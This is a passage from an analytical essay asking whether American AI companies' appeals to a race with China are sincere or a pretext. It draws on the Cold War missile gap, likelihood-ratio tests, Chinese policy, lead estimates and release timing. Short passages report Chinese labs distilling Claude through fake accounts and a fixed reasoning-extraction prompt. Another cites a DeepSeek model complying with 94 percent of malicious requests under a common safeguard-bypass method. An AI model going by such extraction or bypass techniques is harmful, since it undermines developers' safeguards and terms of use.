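By February 1960 the forecasts for that year were lower, but still far too high. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified papers, reproduce them beside the number of launchers that the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast of the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
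| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Arms Control Association counts even fewer Soviet ICBMs at the start, with two in place by the end of 1960, and says the United States never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

Part of the mistake was that analysts compared what the Soviets could build with what the Americans planned to build. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*, a news report from the period, explained that neither country was known to have an ICBM ready to fire, and that the gap would open in the future if the Soviets used all their estimated production capacity. Analysts also kept seeing Soviet test flights and assumed that mass deployment would follow. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and by about 1958 Soviet leaders had evidently decided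 to build a few and wait for a better one.

Several groups gained from the error. The Air Force, which was competing with the other services for money, generally gave the highest estimates. Democrats who wanted the presidency in 1960 used the gap to make President Eisenhower look complacent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting of missiles he didn't have. When his son asked why, he answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

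The case that the Air Force used the missile gap as a pretext looks strongest in 1961. American satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate from that September which the State Department has since published, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented and said there were about 50. It had earlier kept its list of suspected launch sites largely to itself. When a joint working group reviewed some 95 possible locations, it could confirm only the known test range.

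Some evidence suggests that the Air Force's fears were sincere. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted by Bird and Bird, cites a top secret 1959 Air Force memo in which senior officers noted that Soviet security would allow the enemy to develop forces "under concealment". The memo was internal, and its writers seem to have believed in hidden missiles. The joint forecast, mostly the work of a CIA officer, was also badly wrong. Even the bottom of its range for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. An estimate can also be both self-interested and correct. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they had interests of their own, since a smaller Soviet missile force probably weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget.

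John F. Kennedy's part is also unclear. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the popular story that officials kept the truth from Kennedy until he became president. Kennedy had heard lower figures from Eisenhower's officials but preferred the Air Force's. In 1963, however, he asked for a history of the affair, which suggests he wanted to know how it had happened. Even after half a century, with most of the secret papers available, the Arms Control Association concludes that the Air Force and the Democrats clearly benefited, but that it is difficult to be definite about their motives.

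A false claim about a rival can also come true once the rival responds. Fear of the missile gap helped lead Washington to start or speed up about a dozen missile and bomber programmes. During the 1960s, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, Soviet leaders made great sacrifices to match or exceed American missile deployments, and American forecasts of Soviet strength became too low instead of too high. The scare did not cause all of this, because American analysts had already concluded in the September 1961 estimate that the Soviets wanted several hundred launchers. But someone looking only at 1968 would have seen a genuine arms race and might have assumed that the 1957 alarm was justified.

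Albert Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist whose 1959 writing had made alarm about a missile gap more respectable, objected to the lesson many people drew from the episode. He pointed out that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap. American spending on strategic weapons had also fallen since the plateau of 1956 to 1961, whereas a simple action–reaction model would predict that it kept rising. The missile gap shows that an alarm can be false, but it is poor evidence that alarms usually are.

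### Six tests

The census case and the missile gap suggest what to look for in AI companies. The table lists what to expect if rivalry with China is a genuine driver and what to expect if it is a pure pretext, meaning it makes no difference to what the company does.

| Test | If rivalry with China is a genuine driver | If it is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Whose moves do companies respond to? | Launches speed up when Chinese laboratories get close and slow down when they fall back | Launches follow those of American competitors, wherever the Chinese are |
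| Do requests to government fit the race? | Companies ask for things that would help against China in particular | They ask for what they wanted already and add China to the letter |
| Do claims about China rest on evidence? | The claims have sources and change with the facts | The alarm stays the same whatever Chinese laboratories do |
| Do companies back race measures that cost them? | Sometimes | Only when somebody else pays |
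| Would they accept a mutual slowdown? | Yes, if they could check that China was keeping to it | They find new objections |
| What do private records show? | China comes up when managers choose launch dates | China comes up when lobbyists draft letters |

Launch timing and private records are the most direct evidence of why a company deploys quickly. The other tests mainly show whether the company believes what it says about China, and a sincere company may still be hurrying because of a domestic competitor.

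Launch timing can mislead, because a company that releases something every four weeks has a 50 percent chance of doing so within two weeks after any given Chinese release. Even a real response to a Chinese company may have nothing to do with the Chinese state. An American company that loses customers to a cheap model from DeepSeek would react much the same way to a cheap model from France. Haste to deploy American military systems would be a better sign that rivalry between the countries matters, because Chinese companies cannot compete for those contracts. But the contracts also pay well, so money could still be a motive.

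Almost any favour to an American AI company can be linked to China. OpenAI told the Trump administration that beating China was a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. More data might well help American models, so the request is not absurd. It is more useful to ask whether the company would drop the request if China were no longer a competitor, and whether it wanted the same thing before it began to mention China. Ross's staff looked for their reason after he had made his choice, and the corn growers had their subsidy before Kyoto. The details of a request also help, as Yandle found. A company that wants safety tests shortened because of China is making a different request from one that wants them abolished.

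Being wrong about a rival is weak evidence of bad faith, as the CIA's missile forecasts show. How people respond to better evidence reveals more. A claim with no source is also suspicious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Transformer reports that one of the officials later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

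A company's costs from a policy have to be counted net of its gains. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting owls. The same campaign closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Timber prices rose steeply, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit increased by 81 percent. The 320,000 acres alone would have looked like a sacrifice. An AI company that supports chip controls may similarly benefit from them, because they hold back its Chinese competitors while Nvidia bears the cost.

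Willingness to slow down is the hardest test to apply fairly. A company that sincerely believes in the race may refuse an agreement because China could cheat, and the leading company may accept one because it would keep its lead. Accepting a pause that binds everyone is as consistent with fear of American competitors as with fear of China. A company's response to a pause that binds every American laboratory but no Chinese one would be more informative. If it would accept that pause, China was not the reason for its hurry. If it would refuse, but would accept the same pause with China included and inspectors to check compliance, its behavior is consistent with the race argument.

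Private records would be the best evidence, but they are scarce. The few that emerge through lawsuits, leaks and former employees are chosen by people with a point to make. Employees may also write emails with a future court case in mind. A single message that mentions China, or doesn't, is weak evidence. The lack of any mention of voting rights counted against Ross because the file was very large and covered the months when he was pressing for the citizenship question.

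### A worked example

Some tests can change a reasonable person's mind much more than others. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of the evidence if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other view is true. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first view by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio near 1 changes almost nothing.

Suppose a chipmaker says it fears China, and an observer thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or to be using China as a pretext. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

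| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if pretext | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is sincere, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for lighter rules, citing China | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Backs export controls that cost it a tenth of its revenue | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Does not back those controls | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |
| Backs controls that cost it nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 56% |

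Nearly every company would ask for lighter rules, whatever it believed, so the request lowers the observer's estimate that the company is sincere only from 50 to 46 percent. Support for the costly controls would raise it from 50 to 89 percent. Most sincere companies would still keep quiet about the controls, because shareholders dislike losing a tenth of revenue, but a company that was only pretending would have almost no reason to support them.

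A company's support for controls that would cost it money is strong evidence that it is sincere. If it doesn't support them, that is only a mild reason for doubt, because sincere companies often don't either. Support for controls that cost the company nothing is very weak evidence.

The result also depends on the observer's starting point. An observer who began by giving the company a 20 percent chance of being sincere would move to 67 percent after the costly support, whereas the request for lighter rules would move the same observer only from 20 to 17 percent. Arguments over lobbying letters may go on for so long because each side still believes roughly what it did before reading them.

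Collecting more letters doesn't help much either. Ten requests for lighter rules, all written by one lobbying office after a single decision to mention China, provide little more evidence than the first. If they were independent, they would lower the observer's confidence that the race is a genuine driver from 50 percent to 15.

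## Is China racing for the same thing as American companies?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. As far as outsiders can tell, the Chinese government is mostly trying to get existing kinds of AI into factories, schools and hospitals. People who make the race argument often treat the two as one, although they mainly fear the government.

### What Beijing is paying for

China's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care. According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Paul Scharre has a similar view.

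In China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026 and guides policy until 2030, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, points out that this was the first five-year plan since the current AI boom began and since the United States restricted chip exports. The plan was an obvious place to declare a race to AGI, but the government wrote only of exploring it. The Chinese term may also mean something less ambitious than "AGI" does in English, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

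Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued at greatest length that the race to AGI is one-sided. Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A 2025 article for The Wire China, written with the independent researcher Kristy Loke, gives the reasons. Most of China's influential policy advisers think today's AI is a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They want AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so they have tried to get computing power and data to small firms as well as large ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI, and concluded that the race to AGI is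 between American companies.

The Chinese government's handling of computing power is better evidence of its goals than its written plans. Building AGI the American way takes enormous numbers of chips in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to pool them. Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that after Washington relaxed its export controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. A government that expected AGI in two or three years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably have taken every chip on offer. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government that is planning a decade or more ahead and doesn't want to depend on American suppliers.

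ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* offers some evidence on the other side, in a debate between a believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that before ChatGPT, Beijing spent only $300 million on its much-publicised "AI megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The believer replies that in spring 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence".

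The plans could also be a smoke screen for a secret AGI programme, as the China analyst Julian Gewirtz has suggested. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, accepts that nobody can rule this out, but expects the AI+ plan to be the Party's largest effort to mobilise scarce money, chips and talent for AI. The plan directs all of these to applications, and a big secret programme would need the same chips.

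By these standards, the US government is not wholly committed to an AGI race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They add that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which doesn't look like what a government set on racing would do.

### What Chinese companies want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, and the head of Zhipu, another leading developer, all talk about AGI as a goal. Their companies have much less to spend than their American competitors. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI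 and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

China's lower spending is weak evidence that its companies are not racing, although critics of the race story cite it, because a poor company can want the same thing as a rich one. Executives at top Chinese laboratories have complained that a chip shortage holds them back, and one said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic's 2026 paper on competition with China. They would evidently spend more on computing if they could. The government is different because it could have pooled the chips the country already has.

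Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, and storing each number less precisely reduces the memory the model needs. Alibaba has used this method, called quantization, to halve the memory its Qwen models use. Chan describes Chinese developers as racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots.

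The companies also release many of their strongest models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Anthropic argues that large businesses still prefer closed American models. Still, if winning means that the world runs on American technology, as David Sacks defines it, China is plainly a competitor and is ahead in downloads.

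Some Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that language models will achieve it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both think that a true AGI will have to interact with the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring such routes. The Chinese state therefore has some interest in AGI. It funds research towards it, along with much else, and some of that research follows a different path from the one on which OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions.

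Military AI is a clearer case of two governments wanting the same thing. According to Anthropic's paper, the Chinese army hopes to use AI to catch up with the American army and then surpass it, and is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic is not a neutral observer, but the goal is unsurprising. Pete Hegseth wants much the same for American forces, and neither army needs AGI to pursue it.

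### The copying reports

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. American companies complain that Chinese laboratories do it with American models, using fake accounts and violating the terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on coding. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to American senators in which Anthropic blamed Alibaba's Qwen laboratory for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million, through more than 3,500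 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 1,200 in the June letter, so the two counts evidently cover different things. Their periods also overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives more details from the September report. Anthropic tied the 3,500 accounts to a single effort because they all used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of passing some customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

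Anthropic wants Washington to act against copying, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. But two days before the September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

If the reports are right, Chinese companies badly want to match the best American models, above all in coding, the most useful skill for building the next model. That would contradict any claim that they are content with cheap chatbots for factories. But the reports contain little about what the government wants. They also suggest that Chinese laboratories owe part of their position to following American ones closely. Chan thinks copying explains only some of their position, because they also publish technical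 innovations that American AI leaders have recognised as genuine.

Copying may be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut what copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that this will be enough, because customers still have to see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, and a competitor can test that code and train on whatever works.

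### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between six months and a year behind the best American ones:

| Source of the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, from dozens of AI tests | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, from the dates of public releases | about 7 months on average |
| David Sacks | 6 to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk, adding unreleased American models | about 9 months |
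| Anthropic's paper, May 2026 | at least several months |
| Dario Amodei, on China matching Claude Mythos | up to 12 months |
| Institute for Progress, from computing power alone | about 13 months |

The research group Epoch AI dates a model from the day the public can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs almost at once. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the gap between American and Chinese models.

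The last row of the table is instead an estimate of how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could not copy American models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated it from the computing power of the top American laboratories, which is about 16 times that of the top Chinese ones. Going by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The institute then estimated that distillation reduces the gap by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the one Epoch measures. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, and ChinaTalk's writer suspects that following closely also helps in other ways. For instance, training data that is very expensive when new sells cheaply some months later.

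Amodei's figure comes from the news aggregator gentic.news, which quotes a prediction that China would replicate the capabilities of Mythos "within 12 months". Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. The prediction sets an upper limit, so it is compatible with the lower figures. It also concerns one unusually strong model, whereas Epoch averages over many. The gap also varies by skill and is probably narrowest in coding.

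Estimates of America's lead are fairly similar, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason why "every month counts". ChinaTalk's writer starts from about the same lead and concludes that America could slow down without losing it.

Anthropic's *2028* is partly about what a small lead would mean later. In its first scenario, Washington closes the loopholes in chip controls and curbs copying, and America gets the one-to-two-year lead that Anthropic wants. China then can't match the models American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does not act. Chinese models are a few months behind, Beijing deploys them faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI around the world from their data centres.

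The current gap is roughly a few months. The paper's announcement warns of China "even overtaking America", but the full scenario does not go that far. In the scenario, the danger comes mainly from how much more powerful the models will be by 2028 and from Beijing using them well. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, compares the paper to religious doctrine that rests on unquestioned beliefs and disregards contrary evidence. The comparison is unfair to the paper's chip figures, which come from outside analyses. According to one, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the paper does take for granted that Beijing's goal in AI is to lead.

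### What Beijing says

Chinese officials present China as the side that wants cooperation. At the World AI Conference in 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity" and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Earlier that year, Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched an AI safety association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes.

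When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, *China Daily*, the Party's official English-language newspaper, described his call and the support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk as "a coordinated play" meant to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The newspaper's writers compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But they did not dismiss the danger. They argued that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes the risks harder to manage, and pointed to a planned dialogue on AI safety between the two governments. China's standards and internet regulators have also warned that AI may go beyond human control.

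These statements are weak evidence of China's intentions, because state media would call for cooperation whether or not China was racing. A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. The conduct of Chinese companies also does not match the official tone very well. Anthropic's paper reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This does not show that Chinese companies are racing for AGI, but it gives some support to the belief that China would build AGI less carefully than the United States.

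### What American leaders could reasonably have believed

If a chief executive believed in 2024 that Beijing had a secret AGI programme and released a model early because of that belief, fear of China was a genuine driver of the release, even if the programme never existed. The question is then whether someone in that position could honestly have believed it.

In 2024 there was some basis for believing that China was racing for the same thing as American companies. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Politburo had mentioned AGI in 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 shocked even people who weren't lobbying. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, although some sellers were probably worried that cheap models would need fewer Nvidia chips, not that China was catching up. Soon afterwards, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*,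 Amodei called many claims about the threat to American leadership "greatly overstated", but argued that chip controls mattered more than ever.

Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told senators in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "mobilizing vast national resources to try to catch up and surpass us" (Chhabra, 2025). This fairly describes Chinese spending on chips and industry, but a senator could easily have taken it to mean a race to AGI, for which there was much less evidence.

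In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes how such beliefs survive contrary evidence. Several people in Washington told Qian that America needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but when Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. Instead, they tended to bring up other Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is no substitute for advanced chips. Famous researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. People also expect China's surveillance to give it more data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and companies in both countries train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

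Qian attributes the alarm to anxiety, with people mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, much as American analysts of the missile gap mistook Soviet factory capacity for missiles. Alarm that persists whatever the evidence is consistent with a pretext, but almost as consistent with sincere fear.

Some fears of China don't depend on Beijing wanting AGI. Amodei has argued that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to its military uses, and its industrial base might then give it "a commanding lead on the global stage" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Someone who believes this would consider Chinese laboratories dangerous even six months behind, whatever the Five-Year Plan contains. American companies also have unusually good evidence about those laboratories, because they can see the fake accounts in their own records.

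By late 2026, a chief executive could reasonably fear that Chinese companies would catch up and that the Chinese army would use the AI they built. But the public evidence had made it much harder to believe that Beijing itself was racing to build AGI.

### Could the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly worries that Beijing might start racing because Americans keep insisting that it already is. Chinese leaders who cared mostly about economic growth would hear Washington announce a race for global dominance and conclude that they could not let America get AGI first. They would pool their chips and set a deadline, and Americans would take this as proof that China had been racing all along.

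Some of this may already be happening. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its plan to win the race, and a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. *China Daily*'s reaction in September suggests that years of talk about beating China have made it easy to present an American safety proposal as another attempt to do so.

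But China did not get the idea of leading in AI from the United States. The American alarm was a response to the plan Beijing published in 2017. Anthropic makes a similar point about chips, noting that Beijing launched both its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years before the export controls of 2022. American policy may have strengthened China's wish for self-sufficiency without creating it.

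So far, China has not been drawn into a race to AGI. After more than three years of chip controls and talk of such a race, its March 2026 plan still promised only to explore AGI. Rendall and colleagues think that China may yet feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which might look like a first sign of this, but they are short of revenue and have a good commercial reason to stop giving their work away.

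## Which rivals do companies respond to when they release a model?

As far as outsiders can tell, American companies respond mostly to each other when they release models. A Chinese model did hurry OpenAI in January 2025, but most of the other evidence about launch dates, shortened safety tests and private plans points to American competitors.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, after R1 had shaken the stock market, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "an impressive model" and wrote, "We will pull up some releases" (full post in BGR). No other head of a leading American company has said as plainly that a Chinese competitor would make their company release models sooner.

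OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini four days after that post, in line with the schedule it had given before R1 appeared. It had shown the model in December and said it could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman wrote that o3-mini would come in about "a couple of weeks", and it came exactly two weeks later. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written just before the launch, said the date was not necessarily related to DeepSeek.

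R1 may instead have affected the terms on which OpenAI released o3-mini. Around 23 January, Altman promised the model to free ChatGPT users, according to BGR. R1 was free to use, while OpenAI had reserved its earlier reasoning model, o1, for paying customers. The promise came after R1's release but before the market panic, so it could have been a response to DeepSeek or part of the original plan.

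The effect on open models is clearer. Pastor reported that Altman, answering questions on Reddit the day o3-mini came out, conceded that OpenAI had lost some of its lead and said it might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI announced an open-weight model two months later and released it in August. One specialist quoted by Fortune (2025) did not see the announcement as a big reaction to DeepSeek, but thought OpenAI would lose influence among developers if it did nothing.

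OpenAI had earlier cited China as a reason not to release open models, because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own. Both positions could be sincere, since keeping a similar model secret protected much less once anyone could download R1. But OpenAI's concern about China was not enough on its own to predict whether it would release open models.

Meta had more to lose, since its Llama models were the best-known open ones. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. In both cases the American company was responding to a product that competed with its own.

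### Alarms about American rivals

American companies began rushing to release chatbots before Baidu launched the first prominent Chinese one in March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and The Atlantic later reported that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had helped speed up the launch. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology.

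Three years later, at the start of December 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own at OpenAI. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to put off other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, although according to The Verge it had planned to do so later in the month. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said that the alert had helped with the model but was not the reason it came out that week.

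Chinese laboratories also released models in those weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November and said it beat the best American models on some tests. DeepSeek released V3.2 on the day of Altman's memo. If OpenAI had been watching mainly China, Altman could have cited both releases to his staff, but the memo as reported was about Google.

Google's pace in the autumn of 2026 is harder to interpret. It released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The commercial race is the obvious explanation, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But Google could not have built four models in seven weeks. It must have planned the series months earlier, so a rival's launch could have moved a release date by a few days or weeks at most.

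Executives often talk publicly about countries in the same week that they are selling a product. In early September 2026, Altman called OpenAI's new Astra model "a significant step forward" and flew to a meeting of G20 technology ministers, where American officials were pitching their country's leadership in AI. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned the ministers against being "left behind". Huang was talking to foreign governments that might buy Nvidia's chips, and his warning could refer to any rival.

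### Why every release seems to answer another

The table lists thirteen well-known American launches, with the last prominent release by an American rival and by a Chinese rival before each one. Prominence is a matter of judgement, and including every small model and update would shorten most of the gaps between releases. Announcement dates can also differ by a day between time zones.

| Launch | Date | Last American rival | Last Chinese rival |
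|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 51 days before | Qwen2.5-Max, 2 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Grok 3, 7 days | Qwen2.5-Max, 26 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | GPT-4.5, 26 days | DeepSeek V3 update, 1 day |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 days | DeepSeek V3 update, 12 days |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Llama 4, 11 days | DeepSeek V3 update, 23 days |
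| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 updates, 2 days | Qwen3, 23 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days | GLM-4.5, 10 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, 10 days | Qwen3-Max, 5 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Grok 4.1, 1 day | Kimi K2 Thinking, 12 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 6 days | Kimi K2 Thinking, 18 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 17 days | DeepSeek V3.2, 10 days |
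| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, same day | Kimi K2.5, 9 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2 days | Qwen3.5, 3 days |

Seven of the thirteen launches came within a week after an American rival's, and four within a week after a Chinese one. These counts are weak evidence for or against the claim that competition with China drives launches, because releases are so frequent that any date is likely to fall soon after one.

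Suppose rivals release models at random, on average once every *T* days. The chance that at least one of them did so in the *d* days before a given date is

1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

If American rivals release something every 14 days on average, the chance that a randomly chosen date falls within 7 days after a release is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. If Chinese rivals release something every 30 days, it is about 21 percent. With a two-week window, the figures rise to 63 and 37 percent. More than half of randomly chosen dates would fall within a week after an American or Chinese release.

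At those rates, chance alone would put about five of the thirteen launches within a week after an American release and about three within a week after a Chinese one. The actual counts are seven and four. Chance would produce seven or more about 21 percent of the time, and four or more about 28 percent. The rates are only illustrative, but the differences between the actual and expected counts are too small to show that companies are responding to either country's releases. The American count is higher largely because there are more American releases.

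On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing coding models within minutes of each other, which is too close to be chance. But a company can move an announcement by an hour far more easily than it can move a training run, so the timing is evidence that they were competing for headlines, and we can infer little from it about how long either company spent on safety.

A changed release plan is better evidence that a company responded to a rival than a short gap between releases, because it comes closer to showing what the company would have done otherwise. Outsiders know something about the plan in three of the cases above. OpenAI kept to its schedule for o3-mini after DeepSeek released R1. Altman said in February 2025 that o3 would not come out as a separate product, but OpenAI reversed that in April after deciding that GPT-5 needed more time. OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2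 forward after Google released Gemini 3, and this is the only one of the three launches whose date seems to have moved because of a rival. Three cases are very few, and all of them involve OpenAI.

This fits the model of racing teams, in which only the nearest competitor matters. Arbel and Tokson note that American laboratories trade places on the public rankings every month. The best Chinese models rank lower.

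### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for danger. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, according to a summary published the same day, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while some o3 testers had less than a week. One tester said "It's reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

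Accounts of the *Financial Times* report differ about which rivals led OpenAI to shorten its testing. City AM and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* both name Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) instead names open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. Because the first two agree, the American names are probably closer to what the newspaper's sources said. Testers are also much more likely to know how long the tests took than why managers shortened them.

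Part of the change has an innocent explanation. OpenAI wrote that same month that reasoning methods let it improve a model with less training than before, so it released models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deeper checks by experts. A model that builds closely on one OpenAI has already tested may not need another six months of testing. But the testers complained that the work had become less thorough and under-resourced, which faster testing software does not explain.

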